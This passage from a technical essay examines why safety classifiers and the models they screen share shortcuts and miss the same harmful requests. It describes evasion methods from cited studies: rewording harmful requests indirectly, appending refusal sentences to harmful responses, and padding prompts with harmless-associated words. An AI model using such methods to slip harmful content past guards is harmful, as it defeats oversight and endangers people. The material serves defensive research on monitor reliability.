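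### How much of the variation is noise?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation in held-out test accuracy between copies of a model is due to chance. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst copies were 1.4 points apart.

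To find out whether the highest-scoring copies were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. Copies that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Errors on different images were almost independent, so a copy that got one image wrong was about as likely as any other copy to get another wrong. Jordan estimates that with an unlimited supply of test images, the standard deviation of the copies' scores would be only 0.033 points.

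For classifiers with two labels, he also derives a simple approximation for the variance in test scores that comes from chance alone:

variance ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test examples).

With an error rate of 8% and 1,725 examples, the number WildGuard's test set started with, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.5 percentage points. Two copies of a classifier could therefore score a point apart when neither is really better. The formula assumes that two copies disagree about as often as each one errs, so their scores will vary less if they share most of their errors.

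Chance of this kind could explain many of the conflicting verdicts on toxic text, but it can't explain the results on HANS or on the pixelated photographs. If errors were independent, scores on even 100 sentence pairs would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far too small for HANS scores to range from 0% to 66%. ImageNet-C has 50,000 pixelated photographs, so independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points, but D'Amour and colleagues observed 2.4.

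One of the two exceptions Jordan found to his conclusion was unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned BERT-large and BERT-base 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. After removing test-set noise, he estimated a standard deviation of 2.08 points for BERT-large and 0.21 for BERT-base. This calls for some caution about D'Amour and colleagues' text experiments, which used BERT-large. But their copies stayed within about one point of each other on MNLI, so their fine-tuning didn't go wrong in any way that a held-out test would catch. McCoy and colleagues used the more stable BERT-base.

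The other exception was off-distribution data. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet and estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary held-out photographs, but 0.257 points on a set of sketches. This supports the idea that copies can be almost equally good on the training distribution and still differ elsewhere, though he does not know why the variation grows when the test data change. The differences were much smaller than those on HANS, perhaps because HANS targets a particular shortcut and the sketches don't.

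### Accuracy on the line

A stronger challenge is the evidence that held-out scores usually do predict off-distribution performance. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on its training distribution against its accuracy on a different one, after rescaling both accuracies so that differences near 0% and 100% counted for more.

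In many cases the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on new photographs gathered in nearly the same way as the originals, R² was 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit). For 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years, it was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data usually moved it along the line. This suggests that improving a model's held-out score will usually improve its off-distribution score too.

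This is consistent with the seed experiments, because Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracy. Even with an R² of 0.99, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation one tenth that of the off-distribution results overall. That scatter hardly matters when models have very different held-out scores, but it accounts for all the off-distribution differences between models with the same score, such as D'Amour and colleagues' copies. A held-out test can reliably show that a classifier with 95% accuracy is better than one with 70%, yet be no help in choosing between two with 95%.

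Miller and colleagues report that the line also doesn't appear for some artificial image noise or for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images that models check for tumours. Its test images came from a hospital outside the training data, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Accuracy still varied widely when the team averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so the seed was not the only cause. Training on artificially altered images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

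These exceptions fit Teney and colleagues' warning against choosing a model for off-distribution use by its held-out score alone. It is hard to know in advance whether a safety classifier's deployment will resemble the new ImageNet photographs or the new hospital. Ordinary users may write next year much as they did this year, but deliberate attempts to get past the filter seem more likely to break the link between held-out scores and scores in deployment. The datasets with a clear line in the 2021 study were all image datasets, so the study offers little direct evidence about text.

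### Large language models and guard models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied D'Amour and colleagues' full protocol to a guard model by taking many copies with equal held-out scores and stress-testing them for a known shortcut. Cost is probably one reason. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that researchers rarely compare large models across several seeds because fine-tuning them is expensive.

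The closest recent work studies the screened model rather than the classifier. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares refusals across repeated runs of the same training recipe and, as its title says, finds that the resulting models fail on different attacks. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on ordinary instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 on a benchmark of harmful behaviour with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the more general point that language models with equal accuracy can differ in many of their individual predictions.

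Other results suggest that training is fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests a guard model with three seeds. The developers trained versions on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, and evaluated each version on all three test sets. The F1 scores generally varied little between seeds, even on datasets that a version had not been trained on.

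That is evidence against large seed effects in guard models, but three seeds are few, and F1 is an average that can hide differences on particular kinds of input. McCoy and colleagues' copies also looked stable until the team tested one kind of sentence separately.

*TRACE* (2026) trained a detector of harmful responses with three seeds, which also changed the data split. On responses to WildGuard prompts, the AUC was 0.975 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so all three versions ranked the responses about equally well. But the share of harmless responses wrongly flagged at a fixed threshold varied more, averaging 3.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. In a service where nearly all traffic is harmless, that variation would noticeably change the number of false alarms.

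### When every copy learns the same shortcut

In the cases so far, the seed determined how strongly a model relied on a shortcut. But every seed may lead to the same shortcut, in which case retraining with new seeds won't reveal it. If violent words are easier to learn than harm itself, all 100 copies of a classifier might rely on them. They would all let through the request about obscuring haircuts, and a builder who looked for disagreements between them would find none.

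All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' copies mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 development examples, about a third of a typical copy's errors. Some of these examples were conflict cases for the word-overlap shortcut, which suggests that every copy relied on it to some extent. Others required counting or knowledge of the world, and some probably had wrong labels. On HANS, the copies' accuracy was also reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories and varied dramatically only in the sixth.

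The toxicity classifiers probably shared most of their errors too. The public version that Gomez and colleagues used as their reference had an accuracy of 83.4% on ToxiGen's test set, or an error rate of 16.6%. Suppose the retrained copies had the same error rate. With two labels, two copies disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the share of texts that both get wrong is

error rate − disagreement / 2 = 16.6% − 6.8% / 2 = 13.2%.

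About 80% of one copy's errors would then also be errors for the other. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 2.8% of texts. On DynaHate, a dataset that its creators designed to be difficult for classifiers, the public version's error rate was 41.9% and two copies disagreed on only 8.4% of texts. By the same calculation, both copies would be wrong on 37.7% of texts, which is 90% of each copy's errors. The calculation shows that copies can agree on most texts and still often be wrong together, but it doesn't prove that they share a shortcut, because some of the shared errors may come from bad labels or different definitions of toxicity.

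Averaging over seeds doesn't remove a shortcut that the models share. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trained a text classifier on data where a cue involving actors correlated with the label. Averaged over three seeds, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 87.0% on test examples where the cue agreed with the label, 57.4% where it contradicted the label, and 75.9% on examples without the correlation. Pooling the three kinds of examples hid much of the problem, because higher accuracy on the first kind partly offset lower accuracy on the second.

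A stress test can detect a shortcut that every copy has learned, because all the copies will do badly on it. But the builder has to suspect the shortcut before she can design the test. Comparing copies doesn't require a suspicion or labels. She can run the copies on any text and look at where they disagree, though this won't reveal a mistake that they all make.

Teney and colleagues found that different starting values don't always produce significantly different models, so they train several models at once and add a penalty when two of them respond to the same small changes in the input. In their experiments on images, this method found useful features that ordinary training had ignored. When asked about photographs, three of their models gave the same answers most of the time while relying on different parts of the image. A builder could use this method to find alternatives to a shortcut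 that every ordinarily trained copy learns, but would still need a way to decide which model to trust.

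## What changes when the classifier and the model use the same shortcut?

If a language model answers 2% of harmful prompts, its safety classifier misses 2%, and the failures are independent, only 0.04% of harmful prompts get through both. This multiplication is the main argument for adding a second layer, but it doesn't hold when both layers rely on the same shortcut, and a held-out test may not reveal the problem.

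### Counting joint misses

Suppose that the screened model and the classifier each miss 2% of ordinary harmful prompts and 90% of conflict cases. Here the conflict cases are harmful prompts without violent words. Harmless ones, such as the question about killing a Python process, cause false alarms but can't cause joint misses. Suppose also that the two systems fail independently within each group. If conflict cases are a share c of harmful prompts, then

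each system's miss rate = 0.02 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × c

joint miss rate = 0.02² × (1 − c) + 0.9² × c.

| Conflict cases among harmful prompts | Each system misses | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.040% | 0.048% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.083% | 0.85% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 3.8% | 16.2% |

The first row could be a held-out test. It would include about one conflict case among 10,000 harmful prompts, and the builder should expect 4.8 joint misses, compared with 4.0 if the two systems' misses were independent. Chance moves the count by about two in either direction, so she could not tell the two apart with a test of this size. She would need more than a quarter of a million harmful prompts to bring the margin of error down to the size of the difference.

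The last row could represent deployment. Each system performs much worse there than on the test, as expected from the earlier calculations for a single classifier, but the combination's performance drops more. Of the harmful prompts that the model answers, the classifier catches about 98% on the test and 17% in deployment.

Now suppose the two systems have different shortcuts. The model still relies on violent words, but the classifier relies on, say, the formatting typical of known jailbreaks. Each system has its own conflict cases, a separate 20% of harmful prompts on which the other system performs normally. Each still misses 19.6% of harmful prompts, so their separate scores are unchanged. But the joint miss rate is only about 0.7%, because the classifier usually catches the harmful prompts that the model answers.

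The excess of joint misses over the independent rate is

c × (1 − c) × (0.9 − 0.02) × (0.9 − 0.02),

where each bracket is one system's miss rate on conflict cases minus its miss rate on ordinary ones. If either system ignored the shortcut, its bracket would be zero and the excess would disappear. A company that can't retrain the screened model can therefore still remove the excess by fixing the classifier.

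The formula also shows why a correlation measured on one dataset may not apply to another. In this example, the correlation between the two systems' misses is 0.004 on the test and 0.79 in deployment, although neither system has changed.

### When a joint table gives a warning

The test is more likely to reveal the shared shortcut in the middle row of the table, where 1% of harmful prompts are conflict cases. A test of 1,000 harmful prompts should then give about 8.5 joint misses. If the systems failed independently, the expected number would be 0.8, and the probability of eight or more would be about three in a million. The expected number would also be about 0.8 if the two systems had different shortcuts, each with its own 1% of conflict cases.

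She would get no such warning from the separate scores. Each system would have a recall of 97.1%, compared with 98% for a system with no shortcut, but she has no such system to compare them with. Running both systems on the same prompts and making a joint table like the one described earlier takes little more work than the two separate tests, and can reveal a problem that neither test reveals alone. She could also deliberately raise the share of conflict cases by running both systems on matched pairs of prompts.

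But label errors can produce the same warning. If 1% of the 1,000 prompts were really harmless, both systems would usually be right to let them through, adding up to ten apparent joint misses to the table. At the 8% disagreement rate found in WildGuard's prompt labels, such cases could easily outnumber the misses caused by a shared shortcut. The builder would have to read the joint misses herself. Reading a few dozen prompts would take an afternoon, and she might notice what they have in common.

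### Why disagreement stays silent

Most deployment traffic is unlabeled, so a company might send human reviewers the prompts on which the classifier and the model disagree. A harmful prompt that both miss never reaches those reviewers, because the model answers it and the classifier doesn't flag it, as happens with almost every harmless request.

In the example's deployment with a shared shortcut, the classifier and the model disagree on 6.7% of harmful prompts, all of which one of them has already stopped. With different shortcuts, they disagree on 37.7%. A company that replaced a classifier whose shortcut differs from the model's with one that shares it would see disagreement fall by more than four fifths. The company might take this as an improvement, even though the share of harmful prompts that both systems miss would rise from 0.7% to 16.2%.

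Research on LLM judges, which are language models used to grade other models' output, suggests that agreement can be weak evidence when the judges' errors are correlated. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of those shared errors, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", though it was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. That looks more like a shared bias than chance. By the same formula, the two layers in the example's deployment are equivalent to about 1.1 independent layers.

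*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, and averaged 0.24 across different models. Using a different model therefore reduced the correlation more than retraining the same one, but it didn't make the errors independent.

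More careful methods based on disagreement have the same limit. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) studied monitors that detect harmful prompts from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To find out whether a monitor judges the request or predicts the model's refusal, they compared pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. This test can detect when each monitor's score follows its own model's decisions. They acknowledge that it would miss a tendency shared by all the models, because such a tendency creates no disagreements to examine.

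### Labels that repeat the mistake

A joint table needs correct labels. Suppose a third model labels the test data and has the same shortcut and miss rates as the other two. Of 1,000 harmful prompts, including ten conflict cases, it labels about 971 as harmful. It mislabels nine of the ten conflict cases as harmless.

Among the prompts labelled harmful, the builder now finds about 1.2 joint misses, against 0.4 expected under independence, which would give her no reason to worry. The other 7.3 joint misses are among the prompts wrongly labelled harmless, so the table counts them as correct answers by both systems. A better classifier, without the shortcut, would flag about 28 of these 29 mislabelled prompts, while the classifier with the shortcut would flag about 20. The test would therefore record about eight more false alarms for the better classifier.

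Something similar happens when language models grade answers to exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks for answering correctly where the judge was wrong.

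Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same bias in judges that marked free-text answers without an answer key. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, a model's marks correlated strongly with how similar its errors were to the judge's. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations were weaker, from 0.35 to 0.65, but still significant for every judge.

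The team also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger models improved less when their errors were already similar to those of the smaller models, which makes sense because such labels correct fewer of the larger model's mistakes. This suggests that a guard model trained on another model's labels may benefit from a labelling model from a different company, even if that model is no more accurate.

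### One request in three wordings

So far the shared shortcut has been an assumption. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that real systems have one. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public datasets and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. In his example, the blunt version is a demand for a plan to rob an old woman, while in the indirect version a writer asks how a character might quietly take advantage of an elderly neighbour's finances. One version was always the original, and a language model wrote the other two. That model and a second one checked that the request stayed the same. Two people who checked a sample of 100 requests judged the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of them.

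The screened model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight responses to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

He then ran four guard models on the same text, with each threshold set so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. All four flagged fewer requests as the wording became less blunt. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones, and Qwen3Guard fell from 99% to 40%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, fell the least, from 76% to 59%.

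Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 of the requests every time but answered a softer version. For 321 of these requests, Llama Guard 3 let through a wording that Gemma answered. Qwen3Guard did so for 245, WildGuard for 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard for 153.

The figures below are estimates from Karne's published rates, rounded to the nearest ten. They show how many joint misses each guard had with Gemma and how many would be expected if their misses were independent. The last two columns combine the three wordings in equal numbers, for a total of 1,941 prompts.

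| Guard | Indirect wording: joint misses | Indirect wording: if independent | All wordings: joint misses | All wordings: if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 330 | 290 | 380 | 160 |
| Qwen3Guard | 250 | 200 | 280 | 100 |
| WildGuard | 180 | 160 | 200 | 80 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 150 | 140 | 200 | 130 |

Among indirect requests alone, joint misses exceed the rate expected if the two systems failed independently by about 10% to 25%. Across all wordings, they are 1.6 to 2.7 times that rate. Most of the association therefore comes from the wording, which affects both systems. This resembles the invented example, where failures were independent within each group but strongly associated overall. The excess would be different in real traffic because the equal mix of the three wordings is artificial.

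Adding more monitors helped little. Karne also tested three monitors that use Gemma's own activations, which made 21 pairs with the four guards. On the 344 requests, both monitors in 15 of the pairs missed the same request more often than expected if their misses were independent, though usually not by much. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let 163 through, compared with the 149 expected under independence. Their thresholds were made stricter so that the pair together still flagged at most 1% of ordinary prompts. Under the same 1% limit, all seven monitors together let 184 through, more than gpt-oss-safeguard did alone.

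Monitors that use the screened model's activations are especially likely to share its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 ways of building such monitors on 15 models, using reworded harmful requests. The activations just before the model began its reply were the most useful. At the same rate of false alarms, monitors based on them caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. But the improvement tracked each model's own decision to refuse. The team points out that such a score can't catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer.

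### What the rewording experiment can establish

Karne changed the wording but kept the request the same, which gives better evidence of a shared cue than a correlation between errors would. He also looked for the cue inside Gemma and Qwen3Guard, and in both he found a direction in the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. For the 344 requests, changing the blunt version to the softer one that Gemma answered lowered the position along this direction by 3.8 standard deviations in Gemma and 2.1 in Qwen3Guard, measured by the spread of ordinary prompts in each model.

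Karne then altered Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text unchanged. The guard normally flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. When he added the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions, it flagged all of them. Random changes of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated only from blunt and indirect wordings of harmless requests raised the rate to 96%, so the guard seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne did this with only one guard and did not try the intervention on Gemma.

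Most of the indirect requests seem to have been harmful, rather than milder requests that both systems were right to let through. Karne had two automated graders compare Gemma's answers with the original request, and for 297 of the 344 requests both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who checked 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

Bluntness may not be the only thing that changed. The indirect versions had a median length of 46 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 20 for the direct versions and 32 for the blunt ones, and they often used a story or a hypothetical. The human checkers also had trouble telling direct from blunt versions, and they reproduced the full order for only 38% and 33% of the requests. The classifier and the model could be sharing a different cue, such as fictional framing. That would still be a shared shortcut, but a builder would need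 a different test to find it.

### Do related models share more errors?

The overlap in training data described earlier suggests that a guard should share more mistakes with a model from its own family. Karne repeated the main test with Qwen3-32B as the screened model, which allows a small check of this because Qwen3Guard is built on Qwen3. Qwen3-32B refused 470 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. Qwen3Guard let through 62% of these, compared with 71% when Gemma was the screened model. The other three guards' rates were only 2.7 to 3.5 points lower with Qwen3-32B than with Gemma. So Qwen3Guard did no worse with a model from its own family, and if anything somewhat better, though the two sets of requests were different.

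Larger studies of language models do find a family effect, but they measured it on exam questions. Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for accuracy, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on the second leaderboard, and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more.

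Pairs of more accurate models also made the same mistake more often, even when the two models came from different companies. In one odd case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the team knew of no public link between them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for how often two models would be expected to agree given their accuracies. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If this trend extends to safety, improving the screened model and the classifier separately could make each fail less often but make their remaining failures overlap more.

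Not every study finds that models from the same family make more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. After limiting the influence of extreme values, it found that average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 between models, but the correlation was not distinguishably higher within families.

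These studies bear only indirectly on guard models. Kim and colleagues compare the wrong answers that two models chose on questions both got wrong. A harmful prompt has only one wrong verdict, so two systems that are both wrong always agree. Safety depends on how often both are wrong at once, and a classifier that outputs a label may be wrong on different prompts from a model that writes an answer. Still, the studies make it hard to assume that a guard bought from another company will make errors independent of the model's.

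### Are some requests simply hard?

Two systems can also fail together because a request is hard for any system. The request about obscuring haircuts in asset evaluations requires some knowledge of finance, and two models with no training examples in common might both miss it. The cause affects what the company should do, because a classifier without the shortcut would catch the joint misses that the shortcut causes but might do no better on requests that are hard for any system.

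Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied the association between the failures of six safeguards, none of them a guard model. They estimated that differences in how readily an unprotected model produced each kind of harmful content explained 71% of that association. When they repeated the work with a model that refused more, the estimate was 34%. They could not attribute the rest of the association to anything the safeguards had in common.

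Estimates of this kind can mistake the effect of a shortcut for the effect of difficulty. If a request's difficulty is defined by how often the screened model answers it, requests that slip past the model's shortcut count as difficult. In the invented example, failures are independent within the ordinary prompts and within the conflict cases. An analyst who labeled these groups "easy" and "hard" would therefore find that difficulty explains the whole association, even though the example includes only a shortcut and no differences in difficulty.

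Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, prove more generally that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions and the models can make any pattern of shared errors look independent. They also reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used, estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question from the table of right and wrong answers. Most of the excess correlation between models then disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

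That result might mean that the models share no errors beyond what difficulty explains. But when Jo and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's models alone, which probably have much in common, their errors looked unrelated too. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the team added models from other companies. With only similar models in the data, the method had attributed their shared mistakes to question difficulty. The team concludes that it can't tell which explanation is right for the full leaderboard. A builder with only one screened model and one classifier is in a worse position, because she has no other models for comparison.

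Other results suggest that difficulty only partly explains shared errors. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty could not account for much of the trend they observed. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected responses from seven open models to the same prompts. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any model, and only 3.5% of those drew one from all seven, so most failures depended on the model. Still, about 3 prompts in 1,000 drew harmful responses from all seven. If the models had failed independently at these rates, fewer than one prompt in ten million would have done so. Some of those prompts may be hard for every system, and others may exploit a cue that all seven models learned.

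Karne's experiment rules out difficult subject matter as an explanation, because the subject of each request is the same in all three wordings. The indirect wording could still be hard to interpret. His human checkers agreed that the versions asked for the same thing, but they saw all three together, including the blunt one. Testing whether people shown only the indirect version recognise it as harmful would help show how much of the guards' failure is due to a shortcut.

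## Which shortcuts have been found in safety classifiers that scored well?

Karne's experiment points to one cue, the bluntness of a request. Other researchers have found safety classifiers, often ones with good held-out scores, that rely on refusal wording, keywords and sentence form. Most of them tested only the classifier, so their results show a shortcut in the classifier but not that a model it screens fails on the same cases.

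### Refusals in the training data

Feng and colleagues compared the refusals in WildGuard's training data with those in GR-Train, the training set of GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their counts for responses to harmful prompts are:

| Response | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Refuses | Unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
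| Refuses | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies | Unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A classifier that passes anything containing a refusal will get harmful refusals wrong. WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals among these responses, so a random test split has none either. GR-Train has 114, and a classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would lose only 0.26 percentage points of accuracy. A random tenth of GR-Train held out for testing would contain about 11. The team counted only examples whose written reasoning agreed with their label, so the unfiltered data may contain a different number.

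A classifier that flagged every response except refusals would have an accuracy of 89% and an F1 of 88% on the WildGuardMix responses. Its only errors would be the 2,294 harmless answers to harmful prompts. A guard can therefore come close to a good score by learning to recognise refusals, without learning anything about harm.

### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

Feng and colleagues tested whether guards use this shortcut by adding a refusal sentence to harmful responses and leaving the rest unchanged. They used three refusals common in WildGuard's training data and, as controls, three sentences that contain no refusal. They counted a failure when a guard flagged the original response but passed at least one of the three altered versions.

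These are the results on the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set, for five guards whose training data are public. The last two columns give failures as a share of all 282.

| Guard | F1 | Recall | Failures with a refusal added | Failures with a control sentence added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard 7B | 75.9% | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 78.4% | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
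| GuardReasoner 8B | 79.3% | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 74.0% | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 73.4% | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The five guards' F1 scores are within six points of each other, but their failure rates range from 5% to 38%. WildGuard originally caught 67% of the harmful responses, but it missed more than half of those once a refusal was added. F1 would also have been a poor guide to choosing a guard, since GuardReasoner 8B has the highest F1 and fails about three times as often as the guard with the lowest F1.

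For the two Nemotron guards, refusals had hardly more effect than control sentences, with a difference of about one response for one guard and four for the other. Almost any added sentence will change a few borderline verdicts, so the guards' rates of about 5% are weak evidence of a shortcut.

These five guards differ in training data and methods, whereas D'Amour and colleagues' experiments used copies of one model trained with different seeds. Comparing the five guards shows that guards with similar scores can rely on refusal wording to very different degrees, but it doesn't estimate how much that reliance would change if a company retrained the same guard.

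Training data are a plausible cause of the difference. WildGuard and GuardReasoner were trained on the two corpora in which refusals are almost always unharmful. The Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. The developers of Aegis 2.0 had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses that offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject as well as refusing. But all of these responses are safe, so none is a conflict case, and it isn't obvious why they would stop a guard from relying on refusals. With only two pipelines in each group, something else about the Nemotron guards could be responsible.

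The shortcut also appeared in guards whose makers haven't disclosed their training data. The small version of Llama Guard 3 failed on 18.1% of the responses, compared with 4.6% with control sentences. The large version of Qwen3Guard had closer rates of 6.0% and 3.9%. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, by an average of 6 to 7.5 percentage points across two test sets and three placements of the added sentence. The highest rate was 59%, for WildGuard on Aegis 2.0's test set.

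WildGuard seems to respond to the meaning of a refusal, not just to particular words. When the team shortened one of the refusals in steps, the failure rate dropped from 38% to 16% and then to 7%. A fragment of the same sentence that contained no refusal had no effect.

The guards often passed altered responses that they still classified as answers, so misclassifying them as real refusals explains only some of the changed verdicts. Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. When an added refusal changed GuardReasoner 1B's verdict from harmful to unharmful, it also changed the refusal label 66% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

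### A repair that left the score unchanged

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. For each of seven guards, they collected up to 300 cases in which an added refusal had changed the verdict. They used these to identify the internal components (attention heads and neurons) responsible for the change, and permanently switched those components off. They left out the two Nemotron models because those had little to repair.

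The repair barely changed F1, so a builder who looked only at that score would have missed both the fault and the repair. On WildGuard's test set, the seven guards' mean failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while their mean F1 went from 75.3% to 75.0%. WildGuard's own failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, and its F1 rose by half a point.

Average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 stayed level, so precision must have fallen. For the small Llama Guard 3, the published figures imply a drop in precision from about 70% to 56%. Some of the repaired guards therefore flag responses more readily in general, which may explain part of the drop in failures.

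That explanation is unlikely to be complete. The team chose which components to switch off using refusals in one placement, but switching them off also reduced failures for other placements. On BeaverTails, which they had not used for the repair, the mean failure rate fell from 17.0% to 4.0% and F1 rose by more than two points. The guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before. A guard seems able to ignore refusals as a cue with little loss in performance.

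### The screened model's own refusals

Feng and colleagues tested only guards, so their study shows a shortcut in the classifier but doesn't count how often a guard and the model it screens both miss the same harm. Earlier work they cite found a related pattern in language models. It found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, so an opening refusal tends to steer the rest away from harm. In the guards, a refusal had an effect wherever it appeared in the response.

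The model usually stops after writing a refusal, while the guard may see a refusal and overlook the harmful text around it. For both systems to fail through this shortcut, the model would have to refuse and give the harmful content anyway. Such responses make up 114 of the 20,605 harmful responses in GR-Train, or about 0.6%, but that figure is weak evidence of how often a particular deployed model would write them.

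### Keywords in prompts

The violent words in the earlier examples were hypothetical. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for real keyword shortcuts in guards that classify prompts. They began by measuring how strongly each word w in a guard's training data is associated with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y)).

LMI stands for local mutual information. The logarithm is large when the label is much more common among prompts containing the word than among all prompts. Multiplying by p(w, y) favours words that occur often, since a guard can learn little from a rare word.

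In WildGuard's training data, the words most associated with harmless prompts are typical of questions, while harmful prompts are more often commands. A prompt's form is weak evidence of whether it is harmful, since people can ask dangerous questions and give harmless commands.

The team first made meaningless prompts by stringing together up to 100 words associated with the harmful label. WildGuard and NemoGuard, a guard from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 project, generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, compared with prompts made from random words. But these are odd inputs, like the single words that Gardner and colleagues gave their model, and it isn't clear how a guard should classify them.

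The second test is more relevant to missed harm. The team took 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that guards and models tend to misjudge, and appended up to 100 words associated with the harmless label. NemoGuard passed as many as 135 of the prompts and WildGuard 20. About 40 would have passed NemoGuard anyway and 5 WildGuard, judging by the guards' recall on the original prompts, so the added words account for roughly 95 prompts (14%) with NemoGuard and 15 (2%) with WildGuard.

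WildGuard was thus the less vulnerable of the two here, but it was the most vulnerable guard in Feng and colleagues' test, where guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data did well. The studies are not directly comparable because one altered prompts and the other altered responses. Still, the reversal is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that resistance to one shortcut poorly predicts resistance to another.

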